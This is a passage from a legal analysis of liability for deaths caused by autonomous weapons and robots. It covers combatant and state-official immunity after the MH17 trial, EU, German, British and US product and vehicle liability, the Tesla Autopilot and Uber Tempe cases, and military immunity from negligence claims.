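The trial over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 shows that people who fight without combatant immunity can be prosecuted. Ukraine transferred its jurisdiction to the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three Russians, Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Oleg Pulatov, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko. All four had held positions in the armed forces of the Donetsk People's Republic, a separatist group. None of them attended, and only Pulatov sent lawyers, who did not claim immunity for him. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges still considered whether the defendants had immunity, because it would have barred the prosecution.

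They first found that Russia had exercised overall control over the group from mid-May 2014. Russia had supplied weapons, money and training, influenced who became a minister, and coordinated attacks. The conflict was therefore international, and combatant immunity was possible in principle.

The defendants still did not qualify. *The Netherlands/Ukraine, Classification of the Situation and Combatant Status (2014)*, an extract from the judgment that Bamnios prepared for teaching, gives the reasoning. Article 43 required the group to be under a command responsible to Russia, which the court took to mean that Russia had to accept the group as its own and take responsibility for it. Russia denied any involvement, and the defendants had publicly denied belonging to its forces. They therefore had no right to take part in the fighting, and the judges did not need to consider whether the attack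 complied with IHL.

This made the mistake almost irrelevant. The judges thought the missile's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. But firing such a missile takes preparation and a trained crew, and anyone who does it knows that the people on board the target will die. The mistake therefore removed neither the intent nor the premeditation. Like other civilians, the accused "were not entitled to fire at any aircraft whatsoever".

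The court convicted three of the men of murdering all 298 people on board. Dubinskiy and Kharchenko had arranged for the launcher to be transported and guarded. The judges could not establish that Girkin, the group's highest military commander, had known the launcher was available, but they held that he had the power to decide on its use and had accepted attacks of that kind. They acquitted Pulatov because they found no evidence that he had contributed to the launch or could have prevented it. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) records three life sentences and more than €16 million in compensation for the relatives.

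If the defendants had been openly serving Russian soldiers, the court would have had to decide whether the attack complied with IHL despite the mistake. The prosecutors might still have won, since the European Court of Human Rights later found that the crew had done nothing to verify the target. But a crew that had checked carefully and still misidentified the target would have had a strong claim to immunity.

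A separatist who launches an autonomous drone at enemy soldiers and mistakenly kills civilians could face the same charge as Girkin, but a conviction would be less certain. The missile in Girkin's case hit the aircraft its crew had aimed at, whereas an autonomous drone may hit something nobody aimed at. In some legal systems, including Germany's, a gunman who mistakes one person for another is guilty of murder, but one whose shot misses and hits a bystander may be guilty only of attempted murder and negligent killing. A court would have to decide which of these two cases a software error resembles.

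The reasoning on immunity is open to criticism. In his questions for students, Bamnios asks whether a state's denial should matter, and whether the judges could have relied on the facts instead. If denial is decisive, a state can strip its fighters of immunity by lying about its connection with them. The European Court also held Russia responsible for the separatists' actions, so the same men counted as acting for Russia in the relatives' case but not as members of its forces in the criminal case. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service answers that the right to fight depends on openness, because nobody can hold a state to account for fighters whose connection with it is secret. This argument is persuasive for men who joined in the denial themselves, but it would be harsh on a conscript whose government disowned him after a failed drone attack.

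### Civilians who program or launch the weapon

The court in The Hague also refused to rely on Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention, reasoning that it defines prisoners of war, not combatants. The two groups do differ, since Article 4 covers civilians, such as supply contractors, who accompany an army but have no right to fight. But the article also sets conditions for militias that belong to a state, and lawyers have long used those conditions to decide who may fight lawfully, so the court dismissed it too quickly.

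A contractor who launches a drone could therefore be tried for murder while a prisoner of war. IHL does not make it a war crime for a civilian to fight, but the enemy may attack him while he takes a direct part in hostilities and prosecute him afterwards under its domestic law, even if he hit only soldiers. In 2010 Gary Solis, a former US Marine Corps prosecutor who taught the law of war, argued that the civilians who flew drones for the CIA were unlawful combatants for this reason.

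It is harder to say how much of a programmer's work counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the act must be likely to cause serious enough harm, must cause it directly or as an integral part of a specific operation, and must be meant to support one side against the other. Training software in an office to recognise fuel tanks only builds an army's general capacity, so it is probably indirect. Loading the terrain images for a flight to a particular petrol station is part of one attack, so it is probably direct. An engineer who rewrites the software overnight because the previous day's drones missed is somewhere in between.

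The result can seem unfair, because a civilian technician who correctly loads the images for a lawful strike may face a murder charge, while the soldier who presses the button is immune. An army can avoid this by enlisting its technicians and putting them in uniform.

If a volunteer or a company engineer helped to launch the Zaporizhzhia drone, Ukraine could charge him with murder without proving that the petrol station was civilian. Prosecutors would not have to prove that he intended the three deaths if the court followed the reasoning on Flight 17, though the drone's crash into a wall looks more like a missed shot than a mistaken target. A conviction would fill the accountability gap only crudely, because it would punish him for taking part in the attack, not for sending an untried drone past an apartment block.

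### Trial by the operator's own state

Combatant immunity restricts only prosecutions by other states. A soldier's own country can charge him with murder, manslaughter or a lesser offence, including for a careless killing that no international court would consider.

Countries seldom prosecute their own soldiers for mistakes in combat. The US Navy charged nobody over Iran Air Flight 655. German federal prosecutors investigated the colonel who had called in the air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in 2009, but closed the case in April 2010 after finding that he had believed only insurgents were near the tankers. They concluded that he had committed no war crime, and that the ordinary law of murder did not apply because the attack was lawful under international humanitarian law. German law thus protected him at home much as combatant immunity protects a soldier abroad.

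Trying the accused in their own state has one practical advantage in cases about autonomous weapons, because prosecutors there can order the army to hand over its test results and mission files. But the same government may not want those records disclosed in open court.

### The immunity of state officials

When combatant immunity does not apply, a defendant's government may invoke functional immunity. This protects state officials, including soldiers, from foreign criminal courts for acts they performed in an official capacity, even after they leave office. It belongs to the state, which can waive it, and does not depend on whether the official obeyed IHL. If it covered war crimes, excluding them from combatant immunity would have little effect, because a foreign court still could not prosecute a soldier for one unless his state waived immunity.

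The International Law Commission has worked on the subject since 2007. Its draft Article 7 listed crimes for which functional immunity does not apply, including genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. The commission's *76th session* reports that its drafting committee added aggression, slavery and the slave trade in 2025. The commission usually decides by consensus, but it had to vote on this article in April 2026. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) reports a vote of 23 to 4 with 3 abstentions, compared with 21 to 8 with 1 abstention on an earlier version in 2017.

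On 15 May the commission adopted all 17 articles. The drafting committee had merged two earlier articles, so draft Article 7 is now Article 6 (Fife, 2026, *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*). The articles are not a treaty, and at the end of October the UN General Assembly had not yet decided what to do with them.

States disagree about whether Article 6 describes existing law. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), Hua Deng argues that the supporting practice comes from too few states, and some others may have stayed silent because they believe the immunity still applies. Fedorov and colleagues, who assisted the commission's Russian member, report that by his count of an earlier UN debate, only 8 of the 54 delegations that discussed the article called it customary law, and 15 said it was not.

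Russia rejects any exception. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, the foreign ministry's legal director, Maksim Musikhin, told the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2026 that judgments denying immunity violate international law and are not evidence of a new rule. He asked states to return to the articles in several years. That position is hard to reconcile with Russia's own trials of captured Ukrainian soldiers for war crimes, or with the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to search for people accused of grave breaches and try them whatever their nationality. Many of those people will be soldiers acting officially, so the exception for war crimes has a stronger legal basis than most of the others on the list.

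The dispute may not matter much for a Ukrainian trial over the Zaporizhzhia strike. Bimal Patel, the commission's Indian member, argued that some of the cases cited for the exception depended instead on the crime having happened in the prosecuting state's territory. The three people died in Ukraine, so its courts could rely on the same ground. A court in a third country would need the exception itself.

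Article 6 removes immunity only for the crimes it lists, so it would not remove it for careless killings. Even if a careless operator lost his combatant immunity, his government could invoke functional immunity against a manslaughter charge in a foreign court. The state where the victims died would have the best argument for prosecuting him anyway.

A government that denies its part in an attack could undermine that denial by invoking the immunity. Fife reports a proposal to add to the articles that a state may assume responsibility for an official's acts by claiming immunity for him. The idea came from a 2008 ICJ judgment in a case between Djibouti and France. The drafting committee left the proposal out because it raised unsettled questions. If courts accepted the idea, Russia could claim immunity for an officer accused over the Zaporizhzhia strike only by acknowledging that the strike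 was its own act.

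## Strict liability for civilian robots and products

When a lawfully launched drone kills a family through an unforeseeable fault, the relatives have no right to payment. In peacetime, civil law often imposes strict liability for deaths caused by machines, so someone may have to pay even if everyone was careful. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, while vehicle liability in some countries makes the keeper or insurer pay for any harm the vehicle does. The difference matters to victims because proving that a machine was defective can be almost as hard as proving that its maker was careless.

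### What the EU's new product rules require

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot sold in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, even if it kills someone in 2030.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A victim cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian claimant would have to rely on the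 older law and perhaps sue Austria for losses caused by the delay.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it is installed in a machine or runs online, which settles an old dispute. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the robot's defects.

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's objection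 that it is unjust to blame such manufacturers largely does not apply, because the directive makes them pay compensation without blaming them.

Victims seldom have the records that would reveal a defect. Once a claimant has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage was caused by an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer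 may rebut any of these presumptions.

An international tribunal such as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission may draw an inference of this kind but does not have to.

Manufacturers have several defences. They can show that the defect probably arose after the product left their control, unless they caused it with a faulty update or failed to supply a security update while they still controlled the software. They can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development-risk defence closely resembles a claim that an error was unforeseeable, so even a strict regime may leave some deaths from such errors uncompensated. Courts have kept the defence narrow, however. When a mineral water bottle burst and injured a child's eye, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that the defence does not cover a single faulty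 item of a kind whose dangers the industry knows. The maker of a robot that sometimes misreads its surroundings would have a similar problem, since the industry knows that recognition software makes such errors. Member states may also abolish the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue expires ten years after the manufacturer put the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. German law used to limit a manufacturer's liability to €85 million for all deaths and injuries from the same defect. DIHK's *Product liability extended* notes that the new rules under the directive have no such ceiling.

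### The directive that the EU withdrew

The product rules cover companies that make, import or sell a machine, but not a company that uses one badly. Suppose a delivery firm sends its robot out in a snowstorm against the manufacturer's instructions. If the robot has no defect, the victim would have to sue the firm under national law, which in many countries means proving negligence.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

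Some lawmakers want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many companies behind one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about reviving the rules, and quotes a Green MEP's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The product rules already cover exploding chargers, though. The gap concerns the people who use a machine, who are the civilian counterparts of the officers who launch an autonomous weapon.

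### Three kinds of defect in American law

The United States has no general federal law of product liability. Most states hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, while a handful, including Michigan and Virginia, require proof of negligence or breach of warranty. State courts generally distinguish manufacturing, design and warning defects.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a robot that leaves the factory with a loose sensor. Liability for these defects is truly strict, since even the best quality control is no defence. But it seldom helps against software, because every copy runs the same code and an error in the code is part of the design. In the litigation over Tesla's Autopilot discussed below, the judge dismissed the manufacturing claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from its intended design, as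 the law firm WSHB explains. A badly trained vision system would normally not count as a manufacturing defect either.

Courts use two tests for design defects. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other compares the design's risks with its benefits, and in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona said that both tests concern the quality of the product, not the conduct of its manufacturer.

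In practice the second test is hard to tell apart from negligence. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Suppose a company sells 2,000 robots, and a better sensor would reduce the chance of one catastrophic accident across the whole fleet by 4 percentage points. If such an accident costs $30 million, the sensor is worth 0.04 × $30 million = $1.2 million. At $400 per robot it would cost $800,000, so leaving it out makes the design defective. At $800 per robot it would cost $1.6 million, so the design would not be defective, and the families of people whom the sensor would have saved would get no compensation. A judge deciding whether the company had been negligent would do much the same calculation.

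A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Such claims are difficult for bystanders because they never see the manual, so they must show that a better warning would have changed what the machine's user did.

### Vehicles

Since 1909, German road traffic law has made the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the owner, liable for deaths and injuries that occur in its operation, regardless of who was driving, how carefully they drove, or whether the vehicle was defective. The keeper can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a landslide. A software failure never qualifies because it comes from inside the vehicle. Under the ILC Articles, by contrast, a state can plead force majeure for some technical failures that it could not have foreseen.

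In return for strict liability, the law caps damages. A keeper owes at most €5 million for all the people killed or injured in one accident, or €10 million if an automated or autonomous driving function caused it. If the claims exceed the cap, each victim receives proportionally less. Most keepers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Victims who can prove negligence can still sue for more.

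Keeper liability does not apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, so it excludes the small delivery robots that travel on pavements. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) describes a bill, scheduled for a vote in July, that would extend keeper liability to electric scooters, which are also below the speed threshold. The change would not necessarily cover delivery robots, which have no rider.

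Great Britain went further in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, even if the vehicle had no defect and nobody was negligent. Compensation for death or injury has no upper limit. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore get their money without having to argue about software, which is left to companies that can afford experts.

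The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this rule and adds an authorisation system, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act gives the person in charge of a self-driving car immunity from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving while the car drives itself. This resembles combatant immunity, except that the Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine that company or withdraw its authorisation.

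### Three deaths at a filling station

A delivery company runs a driverless robot, about the size of a small van, that travels on roads at 40 kilometres an hour. A manufacturer in the EU sold it in January 2027. While delivering parcels to a filling station shop, the robot fails to recognise a petrol pump and knocks it over, starting a fire. The fire kills a 20-year-old student, a 40-year-old married father of two and a 50-year-old married woman.

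Under the EU directive, the families could sue the manufacturer, and also the software company if a separate one wrote the defective code. Each would be liable for the whole loss. A robot that drives into a petrol pump in normal use has obviously malfunctioned, so the court would presume a defect, and the families would not have to identify the faulty code. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that someone had sabotaged the robot. The station's owner could not recover the cost of the pump under the directive, because it protects only natural persons and does not cover property used solely for business.

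In Germany, the families would have an even easier claim against the delivery company and its insurer, because they would have to prove only that the robot had killed their relatives while in operation. The liability limit for all three deaths together would be €10 million.

That limit would hardly matter, because damages for a death are low under German law. Relatives can recover the financial support they have lost, funeral costs and a modest sum for grief. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice accepted €10,000 per close relative as a guideline for grief. This estimate assumes that each funeral also costs €10,000. The student supported nobody, so her parents would receive €30,000 in all. If the man would have contributed €2,000 a month to his family for 15 years, they would receive €360,000 for lost support and €40,000 for the funeral and their grief. If the woman would have contributed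 €1,000 a month for 17 years, her husband would receive €224,000 in all. The total is €654,000, about a fifteenth of the limit, before any discount for early payment.

In Florida, the families would have to prove a defect, though courts there let a jury infer one if a product malfunctions in normal use. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court kept this kind of presumption and upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that had exploded (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). Florida does not cap compensation in such cases, and juries can award large sums for grief. The manufacturer would owe compensation only in proportion to its fault, so if the jury put half the blame on the delivery company, the families would have to prove that company's negligence to collect the other half from it.

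| | Who pays | What the families must prove | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product rules | The manufacturer and the maker of any defective component | Death, defect and causal link, with the help of presumptions | None |
| German keeper liability | The delivery company or its insurer | That the robot killed someone while in operation | €10 million for all victims |
| British 2018 Act, if the robot is an authorised vehicle | The insurer | That the robot caused the accident while driving itself | None for death or injury |
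| Florida product liability | The manufacturer, for its share of the fault | Defect and causal link, which a jury may infer from a malfunction | None on compensation; usually three times compensation for punitive damages |

If the Zaporizhzhia drone had been a German delivery vehicle, the crash alone would have made its keeper liable, regardless of targets, test results or what anyone knew. If an army had been using the vehicle in combat, special rules on military equipment would have blocked most such claims.

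### The Tesla verdict in *Benavides*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims separately (Fortune, 2025), and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable as well.

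The case went to trial on claims of defective design and inadequate warnings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and neither braked nor sounded a warning although the car had detected obstacles ahead. Florida uses the consumer-expectations test, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The judge also noted that product liability does not make a manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident.

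Much of the evidence would have suited a negligence trial. One expert witness testified that Tesla's software could identify the type of road and already limited the car's speed based on it, yet Tesla chose not to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. He said at least two other carmakers had restricted their systems this way by 2019. He also used the car's records to show that McGee had Autopilot on for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time. When the system locked McGee out for ignoring its warnings, he took two and a half minutes on average to reset it. The expert argued that a week-long lockout, which Tesla later introduced, would have made McGee more careful.

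The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The estate's award implies that the jury valued the loss from Benavides's death at about $59 million, roughly 90 times the German total for all three people in the filling station example.

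About 82 per cent of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so strict liability accounts for at most $43 million. That is a third of the victims' compensation, and the other two thirds, about $86 million, was McGee's share. Under the EU directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A European court that found the car defective would have awarded much less, but Tesla would have owed all of it.

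The size of the award is in dispute. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the parties agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla takes this to mean three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the full compensation, which would leave the award unchanged.

The judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

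The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business associations joined, presents the main objections to the verdict. The groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that ordinary buyers did not expect these features, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other collisions. Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it. The objection about braking is strong because it identifies a real drawback of the alternative. The objection to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads is much weaker because, according to the expert, Tesla could already do this and its competitors were doing it.

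The case also shows how much depends on access to data. In October 2025, according to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. American courts give claimants wider access to a defendant's documents than most European courts do, but here the decisive file turned up only because someone outside the company could read the car's memory. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. Strict liability does little for families who still need forensic engineers and six years to win, and families with smaller claims could not find a lawyer to take the case. In 2023, Tesla won two jury trials in California over Autopilot crashes.

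Florida's Senate Bill 1616, which would have allowed punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems only in narrow circumstances, died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead shield developers from suits over errors that happen when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its session ends in early January 2027.

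### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The company's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

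The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

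Bo's warning that courts may blame the wrong person fits this case fairly well. Vasquez neglected her job, but people at Uber had decided what the software would ignore, which brakes would work and how many people would watch the road. None of them had individually done anything a prosecutor could easily describe as a crime.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, and no court considered whether the software was defective. Uber had good reason to settle. In American law an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the family needed little more than the video of Vasquez looking down. Without a driver, the family of someone killed by an empty robot taxi in Arizona would have to prove that the company itself was negligent or that the vehicle was defective. That is a harder case, even though the company has more control over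 what happens. In Germany or Britain, removing the driver would make almost no difference to the family's claim.

### The economic reasons for strict liability

Justice Roger Traynor made an early argument for strict liability in a 1944 California case, brought after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of a waitress, Gladys Escola. He wrote that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost among its customers. An injury that may ruin one person then adds very little to the price of each bottle. Guido Calabresi developed the point about preventing accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposing that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a robot, that is usually the maker or operator rather than a bystander.

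In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell identified a subtler advantage of strict liability. A negligence rule gives companies a reason to be careful, but not to limit how often they engage in a risky activity. Suppose a delivery company takes every reasonable precaution and its robots still kill one person in every 20 million deliveries. If a death costs society €10 million, each delivery carries an expected harm of €0.50. The company makes a profit of €0.30 per delivery before any liability. Under a negligence rule it pays nothing for the deaths, because it was careful, so it keeps delivering even though each trip does more harm than good. Under strict liability it would lose €0.20 per delivery, so it would have to raise its prices, find a safer machine or stop.

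This works only if the damages reflect the harm. The average payment in the German example was €218,000 per death, which adds about one cent to the cost of each delivery, so the company would carry on as before. Germany's rule thus gives victims the most certain claim but puts rather little pressure on companies. Florida's awards are large enough to change what a company does, but a victim may wait years to find out whether she will get one.

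The argument also fails if the company cannot pay. An operator with few assets can lose only those assets, however many people its robots kill, which is why strict liability for vehicles usually comes with compulsory insurance. The EU's product rules do not require insurance.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell later doubted that product liability is worth its cost. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful about widely sold products, while lawyers and courts cost roughly as much as victims receive. The argument about customers has little force for bystanders such as Herzberg and Benavides, who had not chosen the cars that hit them. A buyer who cares about price and comfort may not care much about the safety of strangers.

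A stronger objection is that strict liability can delay safer machines. If robots kill fewer people than human drivers, but robot companies pay for every death while drivers pay only when negligent, the law makes the safer technology more expensive. The business associations in the Tesla case make a similar complaint when they call the verdict an "innovation tax". The sensible answer is to apply the same rule to robots and human drivers, as German keeper liability does, so that whoever replaces a driver with a safer robot pays less. The same would apply to an army choosing between an autonomous drone and a piloted one, but states have seldom agreed to pay one another for harm without proof of a breach.

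## Why product liability rarely reaches weapons

If an army's drone misidentifies a rooftop water tank as a fuel tank and kills a family, relatives might sue the army or the company that built the drone. If a delivery robot had killed the family, someone would usually have to pay under strict liability. But a wartime claim usually fails before any judge considers whether the drone was defective. Since April 2026, arms makers in the United States have had weaker legal protection than the armed forces they supply.

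### Suing the American armed forces

People can sue the US government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over negligence by government employees, but excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.

Relatives of some of the people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for negligence in operating the *Vincennes*, and the makers of the ship's Aegis system for design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on the combatant activities exception to reject both claims.

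The government had argued that courts may not judge military decisions at all. Two of the three judges disagreed, because in 1900 the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats, and because a court can award damages without directing how the Navy fights. But they held that the exception barred the claim. Congress had not declared war on Iran, yet the judges thought "time of war" included any significant armed conflict that the executive branch had deliberately entered. It did not matter whether the crew had been careful. The judges wrote that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot the airliner down on purpose, and whether the missiles turned out to be "smart" or dumb. By that reasoning, an error by an autonomous weapon would also fall under the exception.

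The court gave three reasons for the exception. Liability makes people cautious, and Congress did not want caution from troops in combat. War harms so many innocent people that it makes little sense to compensate only the victims of American negligence. And few Americans would want to punish servicemen for harming enemy civilians while defending their own lives.

The first reason suits a captain with minutes to decide, but it is much weaker for an autonomous drone. Engineers and procurement officers decide most of what the drone will attack months earlier, when they are not under fire, and the public should want them to be cautious. The second reason is the strongest, but the law of war already distinguishes victims of unlawful attacks from victims of lawful ones, so compensating only the former would not be arbitrary. The third reason is weak because the Act makes the government pay and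 shields the individual employee.

Repealing the exception alone would not let most families sue, because the Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over discretionary decisions, such as which weapon to buy.

### British combat immunity

British law allows negligence claims against the armed forces, but judges have developed combat immunity, under which nobody owes a duty of care during fighting. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered how far beyond the battlefield this immunity extends.

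In March 2003, near Basra, a British Challenger tank mistook another Challenger for an enemy vehicle and fired on it, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Allbutt's widow and two injured soldiers argued that the Ministry of Defence should have fitted the tanks with equipment to identify friendly vehicles and trained the crews better to recognise them. Other families sued over soldiers who had died in lightly armoured Land Rovers. The ministry asked the court to dismiss the negligence claims without a trial.

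The court refused by four votes to three. Lord Hope, for the majority, held that judges should interpret the immunity narrowly and not extend it to planning and preparation, when there is time to think. He also warned trial judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared that courts would end up judging how the country fights its wars, since a commander's choices in battle depend on the equipment and training available to him. His objection has some force, but a rule that protected everything connected with a battle would also protect a ministry that bought equipment it knew to be faulty.

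A British soldier's family might bring a claim over a drone with poor target recognition that closely resembles the claim over the tanks. Foreign civilians would find it harder to sue. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that foreigners cannot sue in tort over certain acts that the government authorised in military operations abroad, a doctrine called Crown act of state. It is unclear whether the doctrine would cover a strike on the wrong house, which nobody authorised. The Overseas Operations Act 2021 also sets a final limit of six years for injury claims over these operations. Foreigners can still win where there was no combat. In 2004 the High Court held the ministry liable to two Kosovo Albanians, Mohamet and Skender Bici, after British soldiers on a peacekeeping mission fired on their car.

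### Kunduz, Chora and Hawija

In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by relatives of people killed in the air strike near Kunduz. One reason was that the law making the state liable for its officials' wrongs does not apply to the army's combat operations abroad. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case, though it doubted that fundamental rights allow such a blanket exclusion. This did not help the relatives, because the civil courts had also found that the colonel had not broken his duties. In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. A German court might therefore hear a future claim over an autonomous drone, but the family would have to prove that a particular official was at fault.

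Dutch courts have been more willing to make the state explain itself. In June 2007, Dutch forces bombarded houses in Afghanistan's Chora valley during a battle with the Taliban. The government said the Taliban had been using the houses, but the district court in The Hague held the bombardment unlawful because the state had not sufficiently explained how it reached that conclusion (Al Arabiya, 2022). If courts applied the same approach to an autonomous weapon, a state that could not produce the mission file and its reasons for choosing the target would lose the case.

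The Hawija case will show how far the approach goes. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the neighbourhood. PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* reports at least 85 deaths. The state says its forces could not have known civilians would be hit. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* reports that in January 2024 the district court ordered the state to supply information to support that claim.

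Such an order is useful only if the records survive. In a June 2026 debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, the MP Kati Piri complained that essential footage from the day after the strike had been missing for ten years. In a note of 13 July, the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) said the suit was still pending and accepted that a ruling could lead to individual damages.

### The government contractor defence

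A manufacturer does not share the government's immunity, but American courts can still protect it when its government contract conflicts with the safety standard a plaintiff wants a jury to apply. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The contract required it to open outwards, so the manufacturer, Sikorsky, could not have met both requirements.

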